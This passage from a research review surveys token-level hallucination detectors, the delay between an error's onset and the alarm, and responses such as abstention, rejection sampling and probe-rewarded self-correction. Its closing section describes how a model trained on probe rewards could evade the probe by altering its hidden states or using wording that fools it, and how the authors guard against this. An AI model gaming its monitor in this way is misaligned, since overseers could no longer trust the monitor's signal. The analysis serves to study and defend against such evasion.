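The error rate in the middle row is close to the one Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-4o's biographies, though they counted facts rather than entities. With one error in 60, a reader who checked every alarm would look up about nine items for each error found.

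Raising the threshold reduces false alarms. For nine in ten answers with 48 true entities to have no false alarms, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.2%. Obeso and colleagues report recall only at a 10% false-positive rate, so their results don't show how many errors a probe would catch at 0.2%. They consider the probes too unreliable for real products, and they drew the same conclusion from their trial of a system that stops answering after an alarm.

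The false-positive rate also leaves out false alarms on words outside the marked entities, because the test scores only the tokens inside them. A live detector doesn't know where the entities are, so it must score every token, including verbs and connecting words. In the last phase of training, when ω approaches 1, the loss does almost nothing to keep scores low outside the marked entities. The real number of false alarms could therefore be higher than the table suggests.

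*Features as Rewards* (2026) describes a test that would expose this problem. The researchers ran a probe with a threshold of 0.7 on answers to LongFact++ prompts and compared every alarm with a language model's separate list of false entities. An alarm on a harmless verb would match nothing on the list and count as a mistake. The list contains only entities labeled "not supported", so details that the search merely failed to confirm don't count as errors.

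### Whole claims and errors of reasoning

Han and colleagues (2025) use probes that score whole claims rather than individual entities. These probes need only one answer from the model, whereas semantic entropy requires several. A score for a whole claim can cover a false connection between real entities, which is where entity labels are weakest. But the probes can't score a claim until it is complete.

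Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, also score single tokens, but their detector, TokenHD, finds wrong steps in mathematical solutions and computer programs rather than errors of fact. They argue that web search and similar tools can largely deal with errors of fact, so errors of reasoning are now the harder problem. That seems optimistic, since *HalluHard* found a hallucination rate of about 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 even with web search.

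TokenHD is a separate language model, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, that reads the question and the answer and gives each token a score. It doesn't need the hidden states of the model that wrote the text, so people who use closed models can use it too. The drawback is that a second model has to process every token.

Four models labeled solutions written by GPT-4o-mini. Each model read a solution several times and copied out the passages it considered wrong. Only 64% of these copies matched the original text exactly, so another model corrected them, which raised the share to 98%. The four models' labels were then averaged, with higher weights for the models that agreed best with GPT-5 and o3, two stronger OpenAI models.

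The weighting made a large difference. Min and colleagues measure agreement by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged tokens that are really wrong) and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a detector flags 100 tokens, 70 of them correctly, in a solution with 120 wrong tokens, its precision is 70%, its recall is 58% and their harmonic mean, F1, is 64%. A simple average of the four models' labels had an F1 of 60% against GPT-5 and o3, while the weighted average had 78%. A detector trained on the weighted labels also did better than one trained on the best single model's labels. Obeso and colleagues used only one labelling model, so combining several in a similar way might reduce the noise in their labels.

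On four collections of math problems, the largest version of TokenHD had an F1 of 64% to 69% on solutions that contained errors. The model it started from, Qwen3 8B, scored 46% to 49% before this training, and QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model, scored 51% to 56%. The smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 61% to 65%. OpenAI's o4-mini was better on all four collections, by 2 to 7 points, but it has to write out its analysis first. On solutions without errors, the largest version wrongly flagged between 1% and 4% of the tokens.

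Min and colleagues' AUC of 0.87 to 0.90 is similar to the probes' result on LongFact, but they rank single tokens within solutions already known to be wrong, while Obeso and colleagues rank whole entities in all answers. The closest comparison is on MATH, where the probe with adapters, trained only on entities and trivia answers, reached an AUC of 0.875 at separating correct from incorrect solutions. That test doesn't measure whether the probe can locate the error within a solution.

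TokenHD's performance depends heavily on its training data. After training on mathematics alone, it scored 49% and 41% on two collections of programs, and adding programs to the training data raised these scores to 74% and 70%. It also did worse on mathematical solutions by Gemini 2.0 Flash, with an F1 of 41%, than on GPT-4o-mini's solutions to the same problems, with an F1 of 65%. Including Gemini's solutions in the training data raised the F1 on them by only one point.

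Min and colleagues designed TokenHD to check finished text. It builds on Qwen3 models, which normally process text from left to right, so a token's score should not depend on later tokens. If TokenHD keeps that design, it could also run alongside another model and score each token shortly after it appears.

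## How many tokens pass before the alarm?

Scores in probe research measure how well a detector separates false tokens or entities from true ones, but not how soon the alarm goes off after a false passage starts. This delay determines how much of the passage a reader sees, or how much text the software must hold back to prevent that.

### Why AUC does not measure speed

Suppose an answer has 90 true tokens followed by a false passage of ten. Detector A gives the first five false tokens a score of 0.9 and everything else 0.1. Detector B gives the last five false tokens 0.9 and everything else 0.1. Both have an AUC of 0.75, because half of the false tokens score higher than every true token and the other half tie with them. But A raises the alarm at the first false token, and B raises it five tokens later. If a test gives each passage the highest score among its tokens, as Obeso and colleagues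 do with entities, both detectors get a perfect result.

De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) show in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* that a detector with a high AUC can still raise its alarm too late. They studied a failure other than hallucination, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. A rule that flags only the last token of any answer that reaches the limit had a nearly perfect AUC, although its alarm always comes too late. Linear probes on different layers of one model all had an AUC above 0.96, but the share of tokens they flagged among the last 256 before the loop varied sevenfold. De Negri and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the threshold in advance at a chosen error rate and then measuring when the alarms come relative to the start of the failure.

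In two of the three models tested, the median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop began. Factual errors may not be detectable this early, because a loop can build up over many tokens, whereas a wrong date takes only one or two.

Testing a detector on part of an answer doesn't measure the delay either. *DRIFT* (2026) describes a detector whose AUC was 4.9 points higher when it read the whole answer than when it read only the first 5%. The detector judges the answer as a whole, so this result doesn't show how long after an error its score rises.

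### The earliest moment for a probe

A probe can't read a token's hidden state until the software has chosen that token. If the software picks "Paris" after "She died in", the model computes the hidden state for "Paris" only in the next step. The probe can score "Paris" before the software picks the following token. The shortest possible delay is therefore zero tokens, but "Paris" is already in the text, and software that displays each token immediately has already shown it.

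A probe can also read the state at "in", but that state is the same whether the software then picks "Paris" or "Passy", so the probe can only indicate that an error is likely at this point.

Scoring candidate tokens before choosing one takes extra computation at every step. *LettucePrevent*, a tool for answers that draw on supplied documents, scores them with a second model. Generation took seven times as long. Hallucinations fell significantly in only one of the models tested, by 26.6%, and that model's tokenization matched that of the detector's training data.

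### The first false token

In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) examined how the signs of error change within a false passage. They used RAGTruth, a collection of answers that language models wrote from source documents and that human annotators marked for unsupported passages. For answers by Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2, they recomputed each model's raw scores for every possible next token. They grouped the false tokens by position in the passage and compared each group with the true tokens.

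Entropy detected the first token of a false passage with an AUC of nearly 0.8, but later tokens in the passage with an AUC only slightly above 0.5. This held for the first, second and later false passages in an answer. Once the model has started a false name or claim, the remaining words probably follow with little uncertainty, as "Palace" does after "Buckingham".

An entropy-based detector therefore has only one good chance to catch a hallucinated passage, at the first token, because the entropy of later tokens is almost the same as in true text. Even the first token is unreliable, since its AUC varied widely between answers.

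Hidden states contain more information about the later tokens. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) trained a small neural network that judges each token separately. In a single training run, its AUC on answers by SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, was 0.900 for first false tokens and 0.716 for later ones.

Even an AUC of 0.900 doesn't give a precise alarm, because only 2.4% of the tokens in this test began a false passage. The network flagged 39% of them, but 68% of its flags fell on other tokens. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about one in 49 of those other tokens. Some of these flags probably fall later in a false passage, which would make them late alarms rather than false ones.

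### Delay and false alarms together

Any detector can react faster if its threshold is lower, but it then raises more false alarms. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, therefore compares detectors at the same rate of false alarms. The method comes from quickest change detection, a branch of statistics used in quality control, for example to notice when a machine starts to make faulty parts. It uses three quantities:

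- The onset, θ, is the position of the first false token in an answer.
- The delay is τ − θ, where τ is the position of the alarm. If the onset is token 40 and the alarm comes at token 52, the delay is 12 tokens.
- The mean run between false alarms, ARL₀, is the number of tokens in error-free answers divided by the number of alarms they set off.

Itkin's main comparison sets ARL₀ to 100, or one false alarm per 100 true tokens. The answers in the test average about 126 tokens, so an error-free answer of that length would set off more than one false alarm on average. Itkin calculates that allowing an alarm in only one of every hundred error-free answers would require a false-alarm rate per token roughly a hundred times lower.

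### The cumulative-sum rule

A detector can judge each token separately or add up the evidence from several. The cumulative-sum rule, known as CUSUM, adds it up:

S = max(0, previous S + ln(p₁(x) / p₀(x)))

Here x stands for the measured features of the current token, p₁(x) is how likely those features are for a false token, and p₀(x) is how likely they are for a true one. The logarithm is positive if the features are more likely for a false token. The alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold h. Because S can't fall below zero, a long run of true tokens can't push it far down and delay the alarm for a later error.

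Suppose a model writes that Marie Curie "studied medicine at Oxford", when she actually studied physics and mathematics in Paris. The values in the table are invented, and h is 3.

| Token | ln(p₁/p₀) | S |
|---|---|---|
| She | −0.6 | 0 |
| studied | −0.4 | 0 |
| medicine | +1.4 | 1.4 |
| at | +0.3 | 1.7 |
| Oxford | +1.8 | 3.5 (alarm) |

The alarm comes two tokens after the onset at "medicine". No single token supplies enough evidence to reach the threshold by itself.

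In practice, nobody knows p₁ and p₀ exactly. Itkin replaces the logarithm with the output of a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier tokens. Subtracting a constant from each output makes S tend to fall on true tokens and rise on false ones.

### A lower bound of 1.3 tokens

The same theory sets a limit on how fast any detector can react with given features:

average delay ≥ ln(ARL₀) / D = ln(100) / 3.5 ≈ 1.3 tokens

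D is the KL divergence between the features of false and true tokens. It equals the average of ln(p₁/p₀) over false tokens, so it measures how much evidence one false token supplies on average. Itkin estimates it at 3.5. To limit false alarms to one per 100 tokens, a detector has to collect about ln(100) = 4.6 units of evidence before raising an alarm, and one false token supplies about three quarters of that on average.

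The figure is a rough guide, because the formula becomes exact only when false alarms are extremely rare and it assumes that neighbouring tokens provide independent evidence. A second way of estimating D gives 2.8, which raises the bound to 1.6 tokens.

### What the detectors achieved

Itkin tested the detectors on 2,700 RAGTruth answers, 943 of which contained errors. Each detector used the same 33 features per token, including whether the word occurs in the source document, whether the document supports the sentence, and the probability that a small, separate language model assigns to the word. The table shows the results at one false alarm per 100 true tokens.

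| Detector | Average delay for the onsets it caught | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, each token separately | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear (decision trees), each token separately | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network, output compared directly with a threshold | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with cumulative sum | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The recurrent network with the cumulative sum reacted fastest but detected the fewest onsets. Most of its lead over the linear detector comes from more accurate scores for single tokens. The nonlinear detector alone shortens the delay by 12.9 tokens, and adding a cumulative sum shortens it by another 4.5.

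Even the fastest detector takes about nine times the minimum delay set by the bound. Itkin traces much of the gap to the network's output, which carries only 0.78 units of evidence per false token instead of 3.5. At that rate, the minimum delay is ln(100)/0.78, or 5.9 tokens. The rest of the gap arises because neighbouring tokens get similar scores, so each adds less new evidence. Itkin also added a feature that compares each sentence with five further answers from the same model, but it made no measurable difference.

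A false passage in RAGTruth is about 11 tokens long on average, since a false token has a 90.7% probability of being followed by another one and 1 / (1 − 0.907) ≈ 11. The average alarm therefore comes at about the end of an average false passage. Itkin's companion paper, *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), gives a median length of only five tokens, so many passages end well before an average alarm.

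These delays exclude onsets that a detector missed. Itkin includes them by counting each miss as a delay lasting until the end of the answer, which raises the average to between 56 and 66 tokens. An alarm before the onset also counts as a miss, because the test considers only the first alarm in each answer. When Itkin cut false alarms from one per 50 tokens to one per 200, more answers reached their first error without an alarm, so the recurrent network with the cumulative sum caught 32% of onsets instead of 19%.

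De Negri and colleagues use random alarms as a baseline, and a rough calculation gives a similar baseline for Itkin's results. One detector in Itkin's tests caught only 2% of onsets and had a delay of 80.6 tokens with misses counted, so the answers must have continued for about 80 tokens after the onset on average. If errors are equally likely to start anywhere in an answer, the answers were about 160 tokens long. In answers of that length, random alarms at a rate of one per 100 tokens would catch about 30% of onsets, with an average delay of about 46 tokens, or about 60 with misses counted.

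When the recurrent network detects the start of an error, it does so much faster than chance would predict, so its alarms do respond to errors. But the share of errors it detects is no better than chance, and its average delay, counting misses, is at best slightly shorter. The comparison is approximate because real false alarms probably cluster, which would leave more answers without a premature alarm.

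### How far these delays apply

Itkin's results come from a single-author paper and one dataset, RAGTruth, which tests faithfulness to documents rather than factuality. Several of the 33 features compare the answer with a source document, so they would not be available for a biography that a model writes from memory. A detector for such text would need other signals and could have quite different delays.

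The features also exclude the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer. Itkin suggests that these might shorten the delay, but the companion paper gives little support for this on RAGTruth. A linear probe there had an AUC of only 0.54 to 0.57, compared with 0.77 to 0.83 for a network that used the 33 features. The linear probe also scored far below Obeso and colleagues' probes for false entities. Differences in the task, the labels or how the probes were trained may explain this gap.

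Delays in live use could be longer than reported. According to the companion paper's list of features, the check against the source document needs the complete sentence, and another feature needs the final length of the answer. Neither is available while the model is still writing a sentence.

Itkin's "tokens" also appear to be whole words. The companion paper labels words, and its total of 2.3 million tokens matches the total in the study of delays. English text has roughly 1.3 tokens per word, so a delay of 11.5 words would be about 15 tokens of the model's output.

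### A claimed delay of 1.2 tokens

Badu reports a much shorter delay for Prediction of Prediction (PoP), the method that uses changes between a model's layers. The PoP score passed a threshold of 0.70 within 1.2 ± 0.4 tokens of the start of an error. In Badu's example, a model writes that the capital of France is Zurich, and the score jumps near "Zurich".

This figure isn't comparable with Itkin's 11.5 tokens, mainly because Badu doesn't give the false alarm rate for it. The rate matters because a detector that flags every token has a delay of zero. Badu does report 71.8% precision and 68.4% recall for tokens in false entities, but the false alarm rate also depends on how many tokens are false. With these figures, the detector would flag about one true token in four if half of all tokens were false, and about one in 71 if 5% were false.

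The two methods were also tested on different errors. PoP was tested on wrong facts in answers of at most 256 tokens, and Itkin's detectors were tested on statements that a document doesn't support. Only PoP reads hidden states. Badu doesn't say whether the average includes errors that never crossed the threshold. Itkin's bound of 1.3 tokens applies only to Itkin's 33 features, so PoP can't be said to have reached or beaten it.

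### How long must a display buffer be?

A display buffer can hide an error only if it holds at least as many tokens as the model generates between the start of the error and the alarm. To delete the whole sentence, it must also hold the tokens before the error, such as "She died in". If the model generates 50 tokens a second, each token in the buffer delays the start of the answer by 0.02 seconds.

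A buffer as long as the average delay is too short, because many alarms take longer than average. Itkin reports only averages, but if the delays follow an exponential distribution, a buffer needs to be ln(10) ≈ 2.3 times the average delay to cover 90% of the caught errors. The table shows this buffer length for three of Itkin's detectors, after converting words to tokens. The last column shows the share of all onsets caught within the buffer, which is 90% of the share each detector caught.

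| Detector | Average delay | Buffer | Added wait | Share of all onsets hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 40 tokens | 93 tokens | 1.9 seconds | 28% |
| Nonlinear | 23 tokens | 54 tokens | 1.1 seconds | 36% |
| Recurrent with cumulative sum | 15 tokens | 35 tokens | 0.7 seconds | 22% |

In Badu's tests, Llama 3 8B wrote about 41 tokens a second, so a 35-token buffer adds 0.8 seconds. The wait would be slightly longer on slower systems. Most readers would probably accept a wait of about a second, which is far shorter than the time needed to check a finished text.

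The more serious problem is that a buffer can't hide errors the detector misses. With the recurrent network, even an unlimited buffer would hide no more than 24% of onsets. The nonlinear detector is slower but catches more onsets, so a 35-token buffer would hide about 31% of onsets. Once the delay is down to a few dozen tokens, better recall would hide more errors than a faster alarm.

For entity probes, the delay is at most the length of the marked passage, because Obeso and colleagues count a false entity as caught only if one of its own tokens gets a high score. Nine in ten marked passages have 13 tokens or fewer, so a 13-token buffer would cover most of the caught errors and add 0.26 seconds. But the probes' recall is about 70%, so about three in ten false entities would still reach the reader with a buffer of any length.

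## What can be done once a detector raises an alarm?

A streaming detector raises its alarm after the model has generated the false words, even if only in a buffer. The software can then stop the answer, discard the doubtful passage and write another, or have the model correct itself in the text. FactCheckmate and HalluCana avoid this choice because they act before the error becomes part of the answer. FactCheckmate changes a hidden state, and HalluCana removes a branch.

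### The same alarms with different responses

The table uses the earlier example of an answer with 60 entities, 12 of them false, and a detector with 70% recall and a 10% false-positive rate. It shows what a reader would get on average if errors and alarms were spread evenly and each response to an alarm worked as intended.

| Response | True entities shown | False entities shown | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
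| None | 48 | 12 | 20% |
| Stop at the first alarm | 3.3 | 0.3 | 8% |
| Delete flagged entities and continue | 43.2 | 3.6 | 8% |
| Delete flagged entities and write new ones until 60 remain | 55.4 | 4.6 | 8% |

All three responses leave the same share of false entities, because that share depends only on the detector, but they differ greatly in how much useful content remains. The calculation assumes that a deletion or correction has no effect on later text, though in practice the effect can be large.

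### Stopping the answer

The simplest response is to abstain, which Obeso and colleagues tested on SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions. They used Llama 3.3 70B with the adapters that roughly preserve the quality of its answers. If any token's score passed a threshold, the system stopped and replaced the answer with a phrase such as "I don't know".

Without the detector, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. In all the models tested, lower thresholds raised the accuracy of the remaining answers but reduced their number. Obeso and colleagues estimate that meaningfully reducing hallucinations also removes about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical for real use.

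Whether stopping flagged answers is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a model attempts 80 of 100 questions and gets 22 right, and the detector stops half of the correct answers and 80% of the wrong ones (an invented figure). The system then gives only 23 answers, 11 correct and about 12 wrong, and its accuracy rises from 28% to 49%. It loses 11 correct answers and avoids 46 wrong ones, so stopping is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least about a quarter as much harm as a correct one does good.

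The same detector would be much harder to justify for a better model. If 72 of the 80 answers were correct, using it would mean losing 36 correct answers to avoid about six wrong ones. To make that worthwhile, a wrong answer would have to do almost six times as much harm as a correct one does good.

Stopping at an alarm suits short answers because they usually make only one claim, so little else is lost. In a long answer about Marie Curie, an alarm about where she died is no reason to leave out her Nobel Prizes. Longer answers also give the detector more chances to raise a false alarm. At a false-positive rate of 10% per entity, even an answer with no errors would stop at about the tenth entity on average. A partial answer can also mislead, for instance if a list of a drug's side effects ends after the third.

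Stopping could still be useful near the end of a long answer, since Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model has used its most reliable facts by then. With a threshold high enough to prevent most early false alarms, the system would mainly cut off the less reliable material at the end. Obeso and colleagues' abstention test does not cover this use, because SimpleQA answers are short.

### Rejecting a sentence and writing another

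*Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling* (Li, Channing and colleagues, 2026) describes SHARS, a method that discards doubtful text and lets the answer continue. SHARS can work with any hallucination detector and needs no web search. The details and figures below come from the paper's page on Paper Notes (2026), an unofficial website that summarises research papers.

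SHARS repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a sentence.
2. The detector splits the sentence into facts and scores each one.
3. The system keeps the sentence if every fact passes and discards it if every fact fails. If only some pass, the model writes a new sentence from those facts.
4. The model continues from the accepted text.

If the detector accepts the year but rejects the place in "She died in Paris in 1934", the model would write "She died in 1934". Giving the model a list of accepted facts worked better than asking it to delete the rejected ones, at least for small and medium-sized models.

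The loop ends when the model finishes its answer, reaches a token limit, or produces a fixed number of completely rejected sentences in a row. SHARS therefore also abstains, but only after several failed attempts. This can happen at the start, if the model has almost no information about the subject, or later, after it has used up its high-confidence facts.

After rejecting a sentence, the system has to prevent the model from rewording it and writing it again. One option is to sample with more randomness. SHARS instead keeps the rejected sentence in the model's context while the model writes the next one, so that the model moves on to another point. It leaves the rejected sentence out of the answer and the detector's input. Keeping the sentence in context produced a higher share of supported facts than sampling with more randomness (69.4% against 64.8%), but a lower share of requests were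 answered (91.8% against 95.6%).

### The detector in SHARS

The detector, HalluSE, adapts the method of Farquhar and colleagues, which turns each claim into questions and measures how far the model's new answers differ in meaning. HalluSE makes two main changes. First, it stores each claim with the entity it describes, so that questions use "Marie Curie" instead of "she". Second, it prompts the model to list every valid answer. The model should then answer "physics and chemistry" each time it is asked for a field in which Curie won a Nobel Prize, instead of varying between the two.

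Paper Notes reports AUCs of 0.729 for HalluSE, 0.662 for the unmodified method and 0.698 for asking the model how likely a claim is to be true, all on claims from biographies with Qwen3-32B. These scores mean that all three methods are far from reliable.

Like the original method, HalluSE misses errors that the model makes consistently. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, notes that agreement between a model's own samples is not independent evidence.

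### More supported facts and fewer false ones

The table shows results for Qwen3-32B on the FActScore benchmark, with facts counted per answer. Self-Endorse is another method that checks a model's answers for consistency. One version of SHARS favours the amount of information, and the other favours precision.

| Method | Requests answered | Supported facts | Unsupported facts | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
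| Plain generation | 99.5% | 9.7 | 8.8 | 52.4% |
| Self-Endorse | 91.8% | 8.4 | 4.9 | 63.2% |
| SHARS, more information | 92.9% | 11.7 | 4.2 | 73.5% |
| SHARS, more precision | 82.4% | 11.1 | 3.1 | 78.4% |

If the counts are averages over answered requests, converting them to facts per request shows that the first version of SHARS removes about 55% of the unsupported facts and adds 13% more supported ones. The second removes about 71% and loses only 5% of the supported ones. HalluCana lost about a fifth of Falcon's supported facts. The models differ, but SHARS likely does better partly because it fills the space left by rejected sentences.

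A mediocre detector can produce such gains because nearly half of Qwen's facts were unsupported. With a model as accurate as GPT-4o, most of the facts it rejected would be true, as in the calculation for lookahead. SHARS could replace these with other facts, but not always equally useful ones. For example, a sentence about Curie's daughters does not make up for leaving out where she died. Huang argues that evaluations should therefore measure correctness, informativeness and coverage separately.

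Li, Channing and colleagues present SHARS as a way to stop early errors from causing later ones. Zhao and colleagues found little of this effect in biographies, so most of the gain on this benchmark probably comes from filtering individual facts.

Rewriting mixed sentences is essential for keeping the share of requests answered high. When the system discarded them instead, that share fell from 91.8% to 54.4%, and generation took 1.6 times as long because the model had to make more attempts. Discarding them did raise the share of supported facts, from 69.4% to 73.5%.

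### The cost of repeated attempts

Paper Notes estimates that hallucination rejection sampling takes about 10 to 50 times as much computation as plain generation. A 300-token answer that normally takes six seconds would take one to five minutes if the extra work ran one step at a time. Parallel processing could shorten the wait without reducing the computation. The conference page for *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling* describes the correction as instant, which doesn't fit these figures.

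Huang points out that a method that can revisit an error has more chances to get the text right than one that writes it once, so comparisons should use equal budgets of tokens or time. SHARS does better than Self-Endorse by that standard, because Self-Endorse needed two to three times as much computation to reach the same precision.

A simpler detector may avoid much of the computation. When SHARS used token entropy instead of semantic entropy, 70.1% of its facts were supported, close to the 73.5% of the version that favours information. Token entropy is a weak detector of false entities in long text, so much of the benefit must come from trying again. A probe might do better with a similar amount of computation, although the system would still have to rewrite mixed sentences.

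### Token-Guard repairs a few words at a time

Zhu, Rong and Luo (2026), in *Token-Guard*, describe a system that tests single tokens, then short segments and finally the whole answer. Each candidate token gets the score

F = 0.6 × cos(h, h̄) + 0.4 × p

where h is the candidate's hidden state, h̄ is the average hidden state of the tokens accepted so far, and p is the candidate's probability. The cosine is higher if the two states point in similar directions. The system removes candidates that score below 0.4.

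This score favours tokens that are probable and fit the preceding text, but it does not measure truth directly. A token with a cosine of at least 0.67 passes even if its probability is near zero. If "Paris" has a probability of 70%, "Passy" has 10%, and both have a cosine of 0.8, "Paris" scores 0.76 and "Passy" 0.52. Both pass, and "Paris", the false one, scores higher.

The system then groups accepted tokens into segments. A segment's score depends on its token scores (50%), how smoothly the hidden states change from one token to the next (30%), and how closely the segment matches the input (20%). With the developers' settings, the system keeps segments that score above 0.75 and discards those below 0.55. If a segment scores in between, the system rewrites its lowest-scoring token and that token's two neighbours, up to three times.

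Finally, the system assembles segments into a complete answer and combines a score for factual consistency, F, with one for logical coherence, L:

G = F × L / (F + L − F × L)

If the combined score G is below 0.7, the system tries again, and after two unsuccessful rounds it returns "cannot answer". An answer fails even when F and L are both 0.8, because G is then only 0.67.

Zhu and colleagues define hallucination as content inconsistent with the input, and most of their tests ask questions about a supplied text. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. Their method raised the average F1 from 28.3 to 51.0 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 44.3 to 54.0 for Qwen3-8B, while the best alternative methods reached 34.7 and 45.8. They report a relative improvement of up to 16.3%, but 16.3 is the difference in points between their method and the best alternative for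 Llama, which is a relative improvement of 47%.

Some of this gain may come from the form of the answers. Token-Guard uses a prompt that requires a fixed answer format, and a short answer in the expected form can share more of its words with the reference. Without this prompt, F1 fell from 56.2 to 43.9 on two of the collections. Removing the token scores lowered it further, to 37.3, so the scores seem to help when the answer is in the supplied text.

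Token-Guard took an average of 113 seconds per question across four collections, compared with about 10 seconds when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. It used about 12,100 tokens instead of 780. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot make up for missing knowledge, which is the usual problem when a model writes from memory.

Repairing so few words creates another problem in long text, because Token-Guard's local repair keeps the hidden states of later segments, which the model computed from the old wording. If the repair replaces a person's name, later sentences may still describe the wrong person. Huang similarly notes that if a repair leaves a wrong entity in place, the model may continue with a fluent passage about it. Going back to before the name appeared takes more computation but lets the model write about someone else.

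Another option is to make a claim less specific. If only the city is wrong, "She died in Paris in 1934" could become "She died in France in 1934". Huang describes conformal factuality, a method that scores the individual claims in a draft and makes the answer less specific according to a calibrated threshold. Its statistical guarantee applies on average, and the remaining text may not be informative.

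### Correcting or retracting in the text

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, trained Google's open model Gemma 3 12B to repair its own errors. They used the LongFact++ prompts from Obeso and colleagues.

Two probes monitor the answer. The first finds the start and end of each entity, and the second reads the hidden states across the whole entity and estimates the probability that it is false. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software opens a separate context and asks the model to choose one of three actions:

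- maintain the statement
- retract it, by identifying the doubtful detail and expressing uncertainty
- correct it, by identifying the error and giving the right fact

The software can replace the doubtful passage with the model's response, and the model then continues from the corrected text. The software can also save the response for later and leave the main text unchanged while the model writes.

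Two more probes score the repairs during training, one for retractions and one for corrections. Both were trained on repairs judged by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. A correction has to contain a true replacement, while a retraction only has to identify the problem clearly.

The reward for each repair is the product of three scores: one from the relevant probe, one for legibility, and one for staying on topic. The original Gemma model supplies the last two. Because the scores are multiplied, an illegible repair gets a low reward even if the probe rates it highly. Prasad and colleagues adjust the reward to keep corrections and retractions at a ratio of about 60 to 40. Otherwise training might push the model towards retractions, which are easier.

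The model learned from these rewards over 360 steps. Prasad and colleagues estimate that the probes' rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, and that having Gemini check every repair with web search would have cost $344,000.

### Where the 58% reduction comes from

With all parts active, the system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Out of 100 errors in the original answers:

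- Training prevented 10, because the model made fewer errors even without the monitoring system.
- Putting repairs into the text prevented another 35 by changing what the model wrote next.
- The repairs themselves removed 13 on balance.

About 42 errors therefore remained. The largest part of the reduction comes from the effect of repairs on later text, which the calculation for the 60-entity answer leaves out. Prasad and colleagues suggest that a visible correction makes the model more cautious for the rest of the answer.

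Much of this effect does not require the training. The original Gemma model achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the same monitoring and with repairs placed in the text. The trained model achieved a 31% reduction when the repairs stayed out of the text while it wrote.

For the 58% result, the model wrote 32 possible responses to each alarm. The software chose the most common action and then the response with the highest probe score for that action. Writing only one response per alarm gave a slightly smaller reduction. In a test with 256 responses, choosing by probe score gave a repair success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than choosing by Gemma's own written ratings.

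The trained model wrote almost as many entities per answer as the original (63.4 versus 63.6), so it did not become more accurate simply by saying less. With repairs in the text, the number fell to 59.1, about 7% fewer. Gemini chose the trained model's answers over the original's in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons, but these answers had no repairs in the text, so the result doesn't show whether readers would like answers that contain them. In rare cases, repeated or severe repairs made the rest of the text degenerate.

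Performance on standard tests stayed similar. The largest decline was on MMLU, where accuracy fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

### How many errors the system finds and repairs

The probe that classifies entities had an AUC of 0.94 on validation data. In streaming use, with repairs in the text and a threshold of 0.7, the monitoring system had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.56, so about one alarm in seven was wrong and the system missed 44% of the errors.

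Streaming use was harder in two ways. The probes had learned from the original model's hidden states but now read the trained model's, and the classifier received entities located by the first probe instead of Gemini's exact ones. The figures do not show how much these conditions matter, because recall also depends on the chosen threshold.

Of the errors that the system caught, it corrected 22%, retracted 36% and handled 42% badly. Applied to the 55 errors that remain before repairs in the example of 100, these rates give the following numbers:

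| Outcome | Errors |
|---|---|
| Missed by the monitoring system | 24 |
| Caught and handled badly | 13 |
| Caught and retracted | 11 |
| Caught and corrected | 7 |

The repairs replace only about one error in eight with the right fact. Retractions are more common and still useful, because the reader learns from them which detail to check. The table also shows that the repairs resolved 18 errors but reduced the total by only 13. The difference suggests that some repairs added new errors, for instance by "correcting" true statements after a false alarm.

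### The same judge at both ends

Gemini 2.5 Pro found and labelled the entities used to train the monitoring probes, judged the repairs used to train the reward probes, and graded the final answers. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation reuses the tools and prompts from data collection, so most labels are consistent with one another by construction.

Using Gemini in both training and testing can make the system look better than it is. Suppose Gemini wrongly marks certain true details as false. The probes learn to flag these details, and the model learns to avoid or retract them. The score then improves because Gemini counts fewer hallucinations, even though the reader has lost true information. Gemini could also miss some kinds of error in both training and testing, and these would never appear in the results.

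Prasad and colleagues checked detections and repairs by hand, which reduces this risk, but the 58% figure is still best read as a reduction in the errors that Gemini detects. In a stronger test, another company's model, or people who did not know which system wrote each answer, would grade a large sample.

### Can a model learn to evade the probe?

A model trained with a probe's scores as rewards may learn to raise those scores without making better repairs. It could change its hidden states so that the probe gives bad repairs high scores, or find wording that scores highly whether or not the repair is true.

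Prasad and colleagues block the first route during training by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. This copy processes the text of each repair, so changes in the trained model's hidden states cannot affect the score. The second route remains open because the scores for legibility and staying on topic discourage strange wording but can't detect a correction that is clear and relevant but false.

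The results give little sign of evasion. The share of repairs that Gemini judged successful rose during training, and the reward probes selected repairs equally well whether they ran on the trained model or the original. The model also made fewer errors by Gemini's count without any repairs, so training improved more than the probe scores. But Gemini had also supplied the probes' training labels, so both could accept a repair that exploits a mistake the probes learned from Gemini.

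Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that longer training could also change the outcome. Their 360 training steps show only that good repairs were easier to learn than evasion up to that point. An operator who wants to keep using probes as a warning system could train one on separately checked labels and never use it for rewards. If that probe raised fewer alarms while a web-based check found as many errors as before, the model would have become harder to monitor.

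## How does early detection compare with checking the finished text?

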